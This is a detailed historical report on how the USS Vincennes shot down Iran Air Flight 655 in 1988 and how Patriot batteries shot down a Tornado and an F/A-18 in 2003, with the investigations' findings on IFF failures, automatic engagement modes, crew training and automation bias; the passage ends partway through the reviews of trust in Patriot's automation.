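# How the US Navy and Army responded to mistaken shootdowns by Aegis (1988) and Patriot (2003)

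## The Aegis and Patriot systems and the three shootdowns

Aegis and Patriot are US air-defense systems. The Navy carries Aegis on cruisers and destroyers, and the Army moves Patriot on trucks. Each combines a long-range radar, computers and guided missiles so that a small crew can detect aircraft and missiles, identify the threats, and shoot them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries operate systems of this general kind.

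On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Here, "mistaken shootdown" means the destruction of an aircraft that a crew or its system wrongly identified as a threat. "Fratricide" means a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, so it applies only to the two 2003 shootdowns.

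Both services kept their systems and changed the displays, software, procedures and training. Much of the later argument concerns how far a crew should trust an automated system's output. To follow that argument, readers need to know how a dot on a radar screen becomes a target and which steps people carry out.

### One track on an Aegis cruiser

The crew of an Aegis ship fights from the combat information center, a room of consoles and large displays where sailors watch tracks and officers decide whether to engage. A track is the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. The Vincennes's computers recorded their data on tape on the day of the shootdown. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) relies mainly on those tapes and gives the history of the airliner's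 track, number 4131, almost to the second.

At about 06:47 Greenwich time, the ship's main radar picked up an aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. It had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Within seconds the computer opened a numbered track, and anyone in the combat information center could then see the aircraft's position, course and speed on the large displays. Those displays could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to read it from a small text panel at a console.

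A new track has no identity. Operators mark it as friend, unknown or hostile based on the object's location, speed, radar or other signals, and response to an electronic query known as IFF. The crew can also automate parts of this work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes three sets of standing rules for doing so, which the Navy calls "doctrine". One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities from location, speed, course and IFF reply, and a drop-track rule clears false tracks, such as weather clutter, off the screen.

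The Vincennes had such rules switched on that morning. The system queried tracks every minute, and one identification rule would label an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Track 4131 stayed far below those limits, climbing to 13,500 feet at a little under 400 knots. Aegis also could not determine the aircraft's type. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised this ability and that identifying an aircraft's type still required human judgment.

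That judgment involved several people. One operator handled IFF and another kept the air picture up to date. They reported by voice, over internal circuits, to the officer who coordinated air defense and to a second officer who sat beside the captain and advised him on air threats. Under the ship's standing orders, only the captain and his tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on his behalf, could release weapons.

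The aircraft approached at five to six miles a minute. The ship began radio warnings about two minutes after detection, first on the military distress frequency and then on the civil one. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the ship's officers told the regional task force commander that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, on condition that they warn it first. The captain, Will Rogers, did not fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and struck the aircraft after another 21 seconds, eight miles from the ship. Seven minutes and five seconds had passed between first detection and the decision to fire, and Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes.

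### How IFF works

IFF stands for "identification friend or foe", a slightly misleading name because the system can identify friends but not really foes. A ship or battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code (operators say that the aircraft "squawks"). IFF has several modes. Civil and military aircraft share Mode III, in which an air traffic controller assigns a number and the transponder returns it when queried. The tower at Bandar Abbas gave Flight 655 the code 6760, and the airliner's transponder returned that code from takeoff until the missiles hit. Mode II is military. Mode 4, the encrypted military mode in use in 2003, requires a transponder loaded with the right key to reply correctly.

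A correct Mode 4 reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend. Silence is much weaker evidence, because enemy aircraft, airliners, and friendly aircraft whose transponders have failed or hold the wrong key will all be silent. A civil reply isn't conclusive either. According to the Department of Defense, Iranian military aircraft had answered in Modes I, II and III and had at times flown along commercial air routes. Crowe added that the Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened US ships in April 1988 had answered in no mode that day. He considered an IFF reading one piece of evidence, never decisive for a captain under threat.

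A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume the contact was an enemy. That rule is defensible for a fleet at war on the open ocean, but much more dangerous near a busy airport.

An operator who queries an aircraft by hand sets a "range gate", a band of distance from which the equipment accepts replies. On the Vincennes the gate did not follow the aircraft, so the operator had to keep moving it. Otherwise, the equipment would continue to accept replies from where the aircraft had been, and the operator could mistake the code of a military aircraft still at Bandar Abbas for the airliner's.

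### One track in a Patriot battery

A Patriot battery does the same job with fewer people and less equipment. According to *Patriot*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical battery has one radar, six to eight launchers and a truck-mounted engagement control station, the only part with a crew inside. The radar handles search, tracking and engagement, and it covers only a sector of the sky. The station seats two to four soldiers. A tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, an assistant sends the launch commands, and a communications operator monitors communications with headquarters and the other batteries.

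The fullest insider account of how these systems engage a target is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air-defense systems. It describes four steps. First, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it. Second, the crew adds information the radar cannot supply, such as information from outside the battery, and applies the rules of engagement to judge whether the object is hostile and a valid target. The third step is the decision to fire. Fourth, after launch, the operators can still abort the missile in flight.

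In the first step, track classification, the system classifies an object as, for example, an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Tactical ballistic missiles are short-range ballistic missiles and were Patriot's main target in 2003. Anti-radiation missiles home on radar emissions, so they threaten the battery directly. IFF helps identify whose aircraft an object is, so it doesn't help if the computer has already classified the object as something other than an aircraft.

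A battery also sits inside a chain of command. A coordination vehicle at battalion headquarters combines data from several batteries, and a tactical director there passes orders down to them. Patriot units operate under Air Force control and normally need permission from an Air Force authority above the battalion to engage. In 2003, however, a battery could fire in self-defense on its own authority at something the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The classification therefore determined which rules applied and how long the crew had to think, and a wrong one could remove the checks that might have exposed the error.

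The launcher is the last link in the firing sequence, and it can fire only in "ready" status. A commander can hold fire by switching the launchers to "standby" while the rest of the system keeps running. If the system is in automatic mode, returning a launcher to "ready" can amount to an order to shoot.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode the system recommends an engagement and fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The two systems have different names for their settings, but the settings match closely, as the comparison by Kahn and colleagues makes clear:

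| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator assigns each identity | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Computer assigns identities | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Computer picks out threats, operator fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Computer fires at whatever meets preset conditions, operator can halt it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

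A crew can automate identification without automating engagement. The computer then labels every track and a person decides whether to fire, relying on those labels. CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous, with a human needed only for the final launch decision, which is a fair description of semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system can also launch without a human, and the operator's job becomes supervisory control, meaning that he monitors the process and intervenes when he thinks it has gone wrong.

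The main reason for that choice is the speed of ballistic missiles. Ignoring air resistance, a missile with a range R needs a launch speed of at least √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it comes down at the same speed. For a range of 300 kilometers, that is about 1.7 kilometers a second, compared with about 0.2 for Flight 655. The Vincennes first detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away and had about seven minutes to respond. The missile would cover that distance in about 50 seconds, and the interceptor would need part of that time for its own flight.

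Hawley is not enthusiastic about automatic mode, but he considers the details of a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too fast for a human to take part in directly. He also thinks that a raid of many missiles at once could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot. The Navy faced a comparable problem in the Gulf, where Crowe defended the presence of an Aegis cruiser by pointing to the Silkworm, an Iranian shore-based missile with a flight time of seconds. But the argument about speed applies only to fast targets. Crews usually have minutes to respond to an aircraft, and problems arise when the system mistakes one kind of target for the other.

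### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond Hawk, the Army air-defense missile that preceded it. The automatic mode was such a break with earlier practice that Hawley once asked an engineer at the prime contractor where its control logic had come from. The engineer replied that the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system against long-range ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. (This lineage rests on one engineer's answer, as Hawley recalled it decades later. His description of how the mode behaves has a firmer basis, because he took part in development studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984.)

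Safeguard needed one human decision, the approval to engage, after which the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable because Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where risk tolerance was very high. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace that is much harder to interpret, so classification and identification errors are considerably more likely. Yet the automatic mode it inherited was nearly all-or-none. Hawley complains that it had few "decision leverage points", places in the sequence where an operator could influence the engagement logic without switching the mode off.

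Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to fight, but the early studies suggested it should not be, at least for conventional aircraft. Hawley calls the control logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the first units received Patriot, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. The mode remained in the system because Safeguard had made it available and some Cold War emergencies might have called for it.

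The Patriot was originally an anti-aircraft weapon. In July 1988, the month of the Vincennes shootdown, the Army deployed a software upgrade that let it engage tactical ballistic missiles, and a second upgrade with a modified missile followed. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode in combat for the first time, against Iraqi Scud missiles. By 2002 the advice on automatic mode had reversed. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army manual of that year made automatic engagement the default and noted how little time a crew has once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. The reasons for this default concerned missiles, but crews applied it in airspace they shared with hundreds of allied aircraft.

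### The three shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the southern Persian Gulf, near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The Vincennes's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending when it was climbing, and that it was sending a military IFF code when it was sending a civil one. The captain decided to fire and turned the key himself. This was a mistaken shootdown but not fratricide, because the victims were civilians.

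On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado near the Iraq–Kuwait border as the aircraft returned to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had falsely reported a tactical ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the fighter happened to be in the area, and the interceptor's own radar seeker, which takes over close to the target, found the fighter instead.

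## The investigations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The Royal Air Force, the US Army and US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war in Iraq, all investigated the Patriot shootdowns. The British released a six-page summary that discusses each cause in turn, and Central Command issued short statements. The Army classified its reports, and the public knows them mainly through phrases that an insider later quoted. The loss of the Tornado is therefore much better documented than the loss of the F/A-18, for which the public record consists of fragments that don't entirely agree.

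### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It worked in parallel with US Army investigators, who shared information openly.

The aircraft, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit at 02:48 local time on 23 March. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply, and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

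The computer made this mistake because its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types available around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

One of the computer's criteria for classifying a track was the lack of an IFF reply. A crew that sees no reply may take this as separate confirmation of the classification, even though the classification already rests partly on it. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

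Why the Tornado was silent is less certain. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment before engine start. A British Rapier missile unit, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered a single query during the whole mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board ruled out his having turned the equipment off. Its best explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not show in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for flying home with a dead transponder, but a crew could use them only if it knew the transponder was dead. (The board also considered the written instructions for that situation misleading.)

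Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode. It might have saved the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board suspected that the codes were harder to get because the battery was isolated. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that this picture would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

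The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that a battery was operating while cut off from headquarters. The term does not refer to automatic mode. The summary doesn't specify which engagement mode the battery was in, and it describes the crew as launching the missile.

McCarthy (2013), in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, reexamined the same findings using a method that treats an accident as a failure of control. The method lists the constraints that should have kept the aircraft safe, then works out why each was violated. One constraint is that a battery needs another way to identify an aircraft if the main one fails. This battery had no backup because it lacked Mode 1 codes and a data link. It depended entirely on Mode 4, so a faulty power supply in one aircraft was enough to remove its only means of recognizing that aircraft as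 friendly.

The Army had reason to expect that some friendly aircraft would not respond to electronic identification. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on a "lessons learned" briefing that an Army center produced after the invasion. According to the briefing, exercises and tests in the region had already shown that electronic means identified too low a percentage of aircraft. Transponders had sometimes jammed because too many units queried them at once.

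The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught this crew to recognize generic threats, with less emphasis on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The speed the Army had trained them for therefore contributed to the deaths of the two airmen. But waiting is risky for a crew that believes an anti-radiation missile is heading for its radar, and the board did not estimate how long a wait would have been enough.

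The board found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles, but that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from misclassification. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command's investigators found no negligence and no breach of existing procedures.

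Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, while the British board listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. Five of the eight concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, its IFF procedures and the battery's isolation. Caplin (2004), the junior defense minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The British version explains more, because the transponder's failure doesn't account for a system in which the lack of an IFF reply and a descent toward an airfield were enough to make an aircraft a target.

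The board also cleared the dead airmen of early press claims that they had forgotten to switch on their IFF or had strayed from the zone reserved for returning aircraft. It rejected the first claim outright. On the second, it found that ZG710 had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to base. Those procedures were written without considering where the Patriot batteries stood or where their missiles were likely to fly. Otherwise, the Tornado might have taken a different route.

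The practical recommendations that the Ministry made public concerned British aircraft and coalition planning. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. On Patriot itself, the British could only send the Americans their report and ask their liaison officers to follow up.

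### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

In the next incident, on 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. According to Central Command, as reported by Fox News, the missile damaged the radar and caused no American casualties. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with the battery, told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that everyone around him thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

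Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that the radar had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. If this is right, nobody was at the controls to notice the error. Central Command's first statement did not include these details, and the magazine did not name a source for them.

The Air Force insisted that the F-16 pilot did not know the radar was American. *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, an article in the journalist's newsletter Trench Art, quotes another F-16 pilot who was unapologetic. He said that Patriots had been locking on to their aircraft regularly and that now there was one fewer radar to do it. One anonymous pilot may not represent the Air Force, but his remark suggests that Patriot had started to lose the trust of the pilots it was supposed to protect because of its errors.

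### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, the Army still needed Patriot to stop ballistic missiles, and crews relied on automatic mode for that. According to Hawley, commanders in the field compromised by having batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

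The arrangement put a person back into the sequence, but it left the engagement mode unchanged and made the launcher's status the only barrier to firing. An order that sounded like preparation could now be the last human act before a launch. For the second look to work, everyone had to remember this and take that look before giving the order.

Standby also did not stop the false tracks. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) described seeing them with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait before the invasion. Nonexistent ballistic missiles kept appearing on the screens, and sometimes a friendly aircraft appeared as one. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the news team that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from the company's representative.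 Raytheon's on-site trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

Others in the Army had already seen the problem. According to an internal report that the Army posted online by mistake and then deleted, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war. The report also recorded that nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. CBS News quoted an Army report that "various Patriot locations throughout the theater" had identified missiles that weren't there. The computers usually corrected these errors on their own, which may be one reason nobody treated them as urgent.

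The military confirmed to reporters that Patriot units had misidentified friendly aircraft and fired simulated missiles at them in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, real missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s.

### The loss of the F/A-18

In the early hours of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Below him, Patriot batteries were defending the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north near Karbala. Intelligence officers had told the batteries' battalion to expect heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads.

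Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, and then only in summary. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quoted from the summary, and together they give this sequence:

1. A Patriot battery took White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the command post that linked the batteries. The center designated the aircraft's flight path as a missile track.
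2. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile. Its crew concluded that they and the unit they were defending were the target.
3. Each report seemed to confirm the other. The operators at both batteries and at the center became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.
4. The center ordered the second battery to "launch status", and two interceptors left their launchers. Soldiers had violated the proper procedures for reaching launch status, but Central Command did not explain which ones or how.

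Hawley explains how an order about status led to a launch, a step missing from this list. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" because he wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher available would engage the track as soon as it came off standby. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. On this account, nobody decided to launch, even though the arrangement was designed to add a human decision.

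Riggs had given a similar account ten months before Central Command published, relying on unnamed Army sources. He wrote that the targeted unit was Echo Battery, and that an officer at the command post ordered it to bring its launchers up, which set off an automated launch of two missiles. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's position, and the symbol did not resemble the false tracks that the soldiers had learned to distrust. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

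Riggs's sources told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile on the radar of the battery that shot it down. The British board contradicts this, so their reliability is open to question. Their account of the order to the launchers looks fairly solid, however, because it agrees with Hawley, who read documents from the boards of inquiry, and with the words "launch status" in Central Command's summary.

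White saw the missiles and radioed his wingman. Navy officials told his father that he tried to evade them and had less than ten seconds to do so, according to NBC News, or probably about four, according to CBS News. Both interceptors were PAC-3s, the newest type, which destroys a target by hitting it.

### Where the accounts differ

The accounts disagree about what was on the radar. According to Central Command's summary, the crews misidentified a real aircraft. Hawley (2007) also described a real aircraft, writing in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. By 2017 he was describing a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. In that account, the interceptor found White's aircraft because the missile it was sent to intercept did not exist.

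Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, had suggested a similar mechanism in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He thought that batteries close together might pick up each other's radar signals and compute false targets from them, which the system could then associate with real aircraft nearby. He also pointed out that two of the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets, as if they had first been heading toward something else. Postol had no access to the classified reports and offered this as a hypothesis.

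The account from Riggs's sources fits Central Command's version better. They said the symbol for the other F/A-18, White's lead, changed on the screen from an unknown target to a second ballistic missile, which suggests that a real aircraft was mislabeled.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether the computer misclassified a real aircraft or interference created the track, and the remedy would depend on which happened. Better classification criteria would help in the first case. In the second, the Army would have to deal with the interference and with a seeker that could accept the wrong object, and tighter criteria alone might not be enough.

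Accounts also disagree about whether anybody chose to fire. In the Washington Post's paraphrase, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator who approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". That would be a careless approval in semi-automatic mode. In Hawley's account, the system was in automatic mode and a person did not realize he was authorizing anything. His version fits Central Command's wording better, because an order to "launch status" is not an order to launch. But the procedural violation that Central Command mentions could fit either account.

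### What happened after the launch

The missile track disappeared from Echo Battery's screens, and the crew celebrated a successful intercept. Hawley has never believed the crew knew at the time what they had hit.

According to Riggs, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down White's lead. Alpha had orders to launch at the second false missile, but it was farther to the rear and so had more time, and its officers held their fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, while Echo was out of contact with its command post, its radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo had the authority to fire in that situation, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

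The Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging anything, even in self-defense, without specific approval from the Air Force authority for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that, so the decision in effect stopped Patriot from doing its job. He doesn't date the decision, and if Riggs is right about Echo's authority on 3 April, the restriction had not yet reached every battery. American Patriots fired no more missiles in the campaign. No more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

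### The Army board's criticism and the reprimand

The Army's own board of inquiry examined how the Army prepared its crews, as well as the events of the two nights. Its reports are classified, but Hawley's team read documents from the inquiries in 2004 at the request of the general who commanded the Army's air-defense center, and Hawley published some of the wording in 2007. The investigators criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" at the expense of high-level judgment. The Army board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and wanted the Army to reexamine how much expertise the system required.

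Other evidence supports this. The lessons-learned briefing that Government Executive described had found that the Army had trained tactical control officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". The British board had found that the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not focused on identifying false alarms. These findings aren't fully independent, since the British and American investigators exchanged evidence, but the British had no obvious reason to repeat a criticism of American training that they didn't agree with.

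The board also recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general, for not terminating the engagement. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the board thought he had enough evidence after the launch to see that something was wrong.

Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the reasoning behind it an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency, once the outcome is known, to overestimate how clear the warning signs were. The board knew that the track was an F/A-18, while the director had matching reports from two batteries, a predicted impact on American soldiers and a system that the Army had taught him to trust. Hawley argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged.

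The board's view has some support. If Riggs is right about the tab that showed a target's speed, the information was available, and Alpha Battery's officers, with the same equipment and presumably similar training, did stop to check. But they had more time, and they were deciding whether to launch, while the director would have had to abort missiles already in the air. If White had less than ten seconds between seeing the launch and being hit, the director had about as long to notice a launch he had not intended, look up the data, understand it and give the order to abort. Few people could do that, and the Army had apparently not trained him for it.

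The board blamed the Army for drilling its crews instead of teaching them judgment, which also makes it hard to justify reprimanding one officer for a failure of judgment. A reprimand for the procedural violations that Central Command said soldiers had committed might have been easier to justify, because a violation of procedure doesn't depend on what the target turned out to be. Hawley does not discuss those violations, and without the details outsiders can't tell who committed them.

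Hawley's disagreement with the board was narrow. When the senior officer who had led the inquiry asked his opinion, Hawley replied that human factors research supported the inquiry's conclusions and recommendations. He had already warned in 2007 against blaming operators too much for problems that began years earlier with designers, trainers and commanders.

The Army seems not to have followed the recommendation. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he didn't hold the soldiers responsible. He was angrier that, as he saw it, the Army had not warned Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

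### What remains classified

The Army's board reports were still classified when Hawley quoted them in 2007, and so was the full study of Patriot's performance in the war by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. Central Command's public summary does not explain why two batteries mistook a fighter for a ballistic missile. The Army and Central Command would not comment to MIT Technology Review beyond their official reports, and Raytheon declined interviews. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* acknowledged both shootdowns and said that Patriot had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but gave no figure for false tracks.

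The eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, show how often Patriot was wrong when it fired, but not how often it displayed a false missile and the crew held fire or the computer corrected the error. Without that figure, nobody outside the Army can tell whether the crews of 2003 were unusually trusting or had rejected dozens of false alarms before accepting one.

Because of the secrecy, readers also depend on Hawley for the Army board's views. He had access, and he has been consistent about training for many years. But he chose which phrases to quote, and they support his own position on automation. The board may have written just as sharply about interference, software or the seeker without the public knowing.

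Even declassification might not resolve the F/A-18 case. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working that night. Soldiers had complained to his team that the recorders often broke down and that spares were scarce. If Riggs is right, the Army's investigators had no complete recording of what the operators saw, and they too had to rely heavily on people's memories.

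## Two reviews of trust in Patriot's automation

The boards of inquiry investigated what happened on two particular nights. Two further reviews examined Patriot as a whole, to find out why its crews relied so heavily on the computer. A task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers, carried out one. Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory carried out the other, at the request of the general who ran the Army's air-defense center. Both groups wanted people to have more control over the decision to fire, but they identified different obstacles.

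### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

Michael Wynne, the acting undersecretary of defense for acquisition, commissioned the task force in June 2003, according to SpaceNews. Its members included retired generals, engineers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and people from defense companies. It met seven times between August 2003 and April 2004 and heard from the Army's program office, the Army inspector general, Central Command, Air Force investigators and Raytheon, among others. It finished in June 2004. Its full report is secret, but the Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary with three pages of findings.

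The task force had to draw lessons from Patriot's whole performance in Iraq, including the shootdowns, and judge whether the Army could build those lessons into Patriot and its planned successor. It thought the Army could, and it also identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns.

One was IFF, where Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". This did not surprise the task force, because many training exercises had shown the same thing, but it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* relayed an explanation from Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, who said the Pentagon had never treated IFF as being as important as expensive, highly visible programs. Coyle also told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had exposed communications problems in telling friend from foe. In 1995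 he had reported that the services' systems used different message formats, terms and methods of matching tracks.

The task force wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4 and add protections that did not depend on it, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. But the Tornado's crew had been following the published return procedure, so a corridor helps only if Patriot crews know where it runs and do not fire on aircraft inside it.

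The task force also criticized the lack of shared awareness among Patriot, the Aegis ships and AWACS, the Air Force's airborne radar. The communication links, the means of matching tracks and the overall design for sharing information did not exist, though people tended to assume that the systems routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks to give everyone the same picture. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in Iraq even that was sometimes weak.

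The remaining shortfall concerned Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The task force described this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1, though its figures give a ratio closer to 4,600 to 1. It called for more operator involvement and control, which would require new software and displays and different training.

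Hawley later published two slightly more specific, unclassified extracts from the full report. In them, the task force asked for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy instead of a fully automated one, and for training on confusing scenarios with surprises that trainees hadn't been briefed on.

A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the findings confirmed that Patriot had performed as designed. This is compatible with the task force's criticism that the design and the protocol were poorly suited to the war.

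Government Executive reported that the Army's 2003 lessons-learned briefing recommended operating the systems manually instead of leaving them on automatic. The task force heard that briefing at its last listed meeting but did not make the same recommendation. It considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success and asked only for "more operator oversight and control of major system actions".

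The task force expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with missiles and hostile aircraft arriving together. Operators would then have more reason to check what the computer was doing but less time to do it, a problem the summary does not resolve. Coyle thought operators could have more say in the decision to fire without adding much delay, but he gave SpaceNews no figures.

### General Vane's question

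In 2004 the director of Hawley's organization forwarded him a message from Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, Texas, the home of Army air defense. Vane asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job that he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By Hawley's account, he told the director that he knew what the message was about and that the shootdowns had not surprised him.

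Vane already blamed a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and an "absolute trust in automation". He wanted an explanation of how the air-defense branch had reached a point where such incidents were, in Hawley's paraphrase, almost inevitable, rather than another analysis of the two nights.

The resulting study, the Patriot Vigilance project, took most of the summer and fall of 2004. The team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. It followed published guides to investigating human error and doing case-study research. The team briefed Vane in October. In his 2007 account, Hawley does not say how many people the team interviewed and does not mention interviews with the crews who had fired.

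The team presented its explanation as a "logic model", a diagram whose boxes and arrows lead from early design decisions to the moment of firing. Hawley described it as a broad, conceptual explanation. The diagram does not show what each operator did or how much each cause contributed.

### From design to automation bias

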